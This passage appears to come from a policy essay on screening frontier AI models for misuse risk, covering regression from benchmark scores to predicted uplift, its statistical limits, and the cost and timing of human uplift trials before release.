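Evaluators could use the regression that Vaccaro and colleagues propose to predict each model's uplift from its benchmark scores, instead of sorting models into two groups. This uses the full range of uplift and gives developers a reason to find the benchmarks that predict it best. It also needs more data than anyone has published. Only Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 have both a VCT score and a numerical uplift ratio. A straight line through those two points predicts a ratio of about 2.7 for a model that scores 52%, but the error in that prediction can't be estimated because a line fits any two points exactly.

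Adding a third or fourth model wouldn't help much. In a regression with one benchmark, the 95% prediction interval for a new model with an average score extends about 15 standard deviations of the regression's errors in each direction with three models, and about 2.4 with ten. Each additional benchmark in the regression requires more models.

Overall benchmark scores can also be too coarse for this purpose. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes an attempt to convert scores on two cyberattack benchmarks into estimates of uplift. Developers often publish only an overall score, so the researchers had to work out which tasks a model could probably solve. The time people need for a task was an imperfect guide, because a model that solves a 40-minute task may fail a shorter one. Developers could remove this guesswork by publishing results for each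 task.

Vaccaro and colleagues would use regression to predict uplift and run a human trial whenever the prediction crossed a set limit. The prediction is then another screen with a cut-off, and the developer still needs to know how often it misses a dangerous model. Evaluators could use the same enrolled models and trials for both the regression and the accuracy analysis.

Running a trial for every major release would make the screen unnecessary, but it would take too long. SecureBio had access to pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for one week, from 2 to 9 April 2026, whereas Active Site's participants worked for eight weeks. Four frontier models came out during that trial. At that pace, about 26 would come out each year, and testing them all in laboratory trials at Active Site's price would cost about $49 million a year. Large developers could probably afford that, especially if models shared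 comparison groups, but most of the models would be released before their results arrived.

Late trial results are still useful for an accuracy study because they show whether the screen was right and help developers improve it for the next model. But developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so they should run the trial before releasing a model for download.
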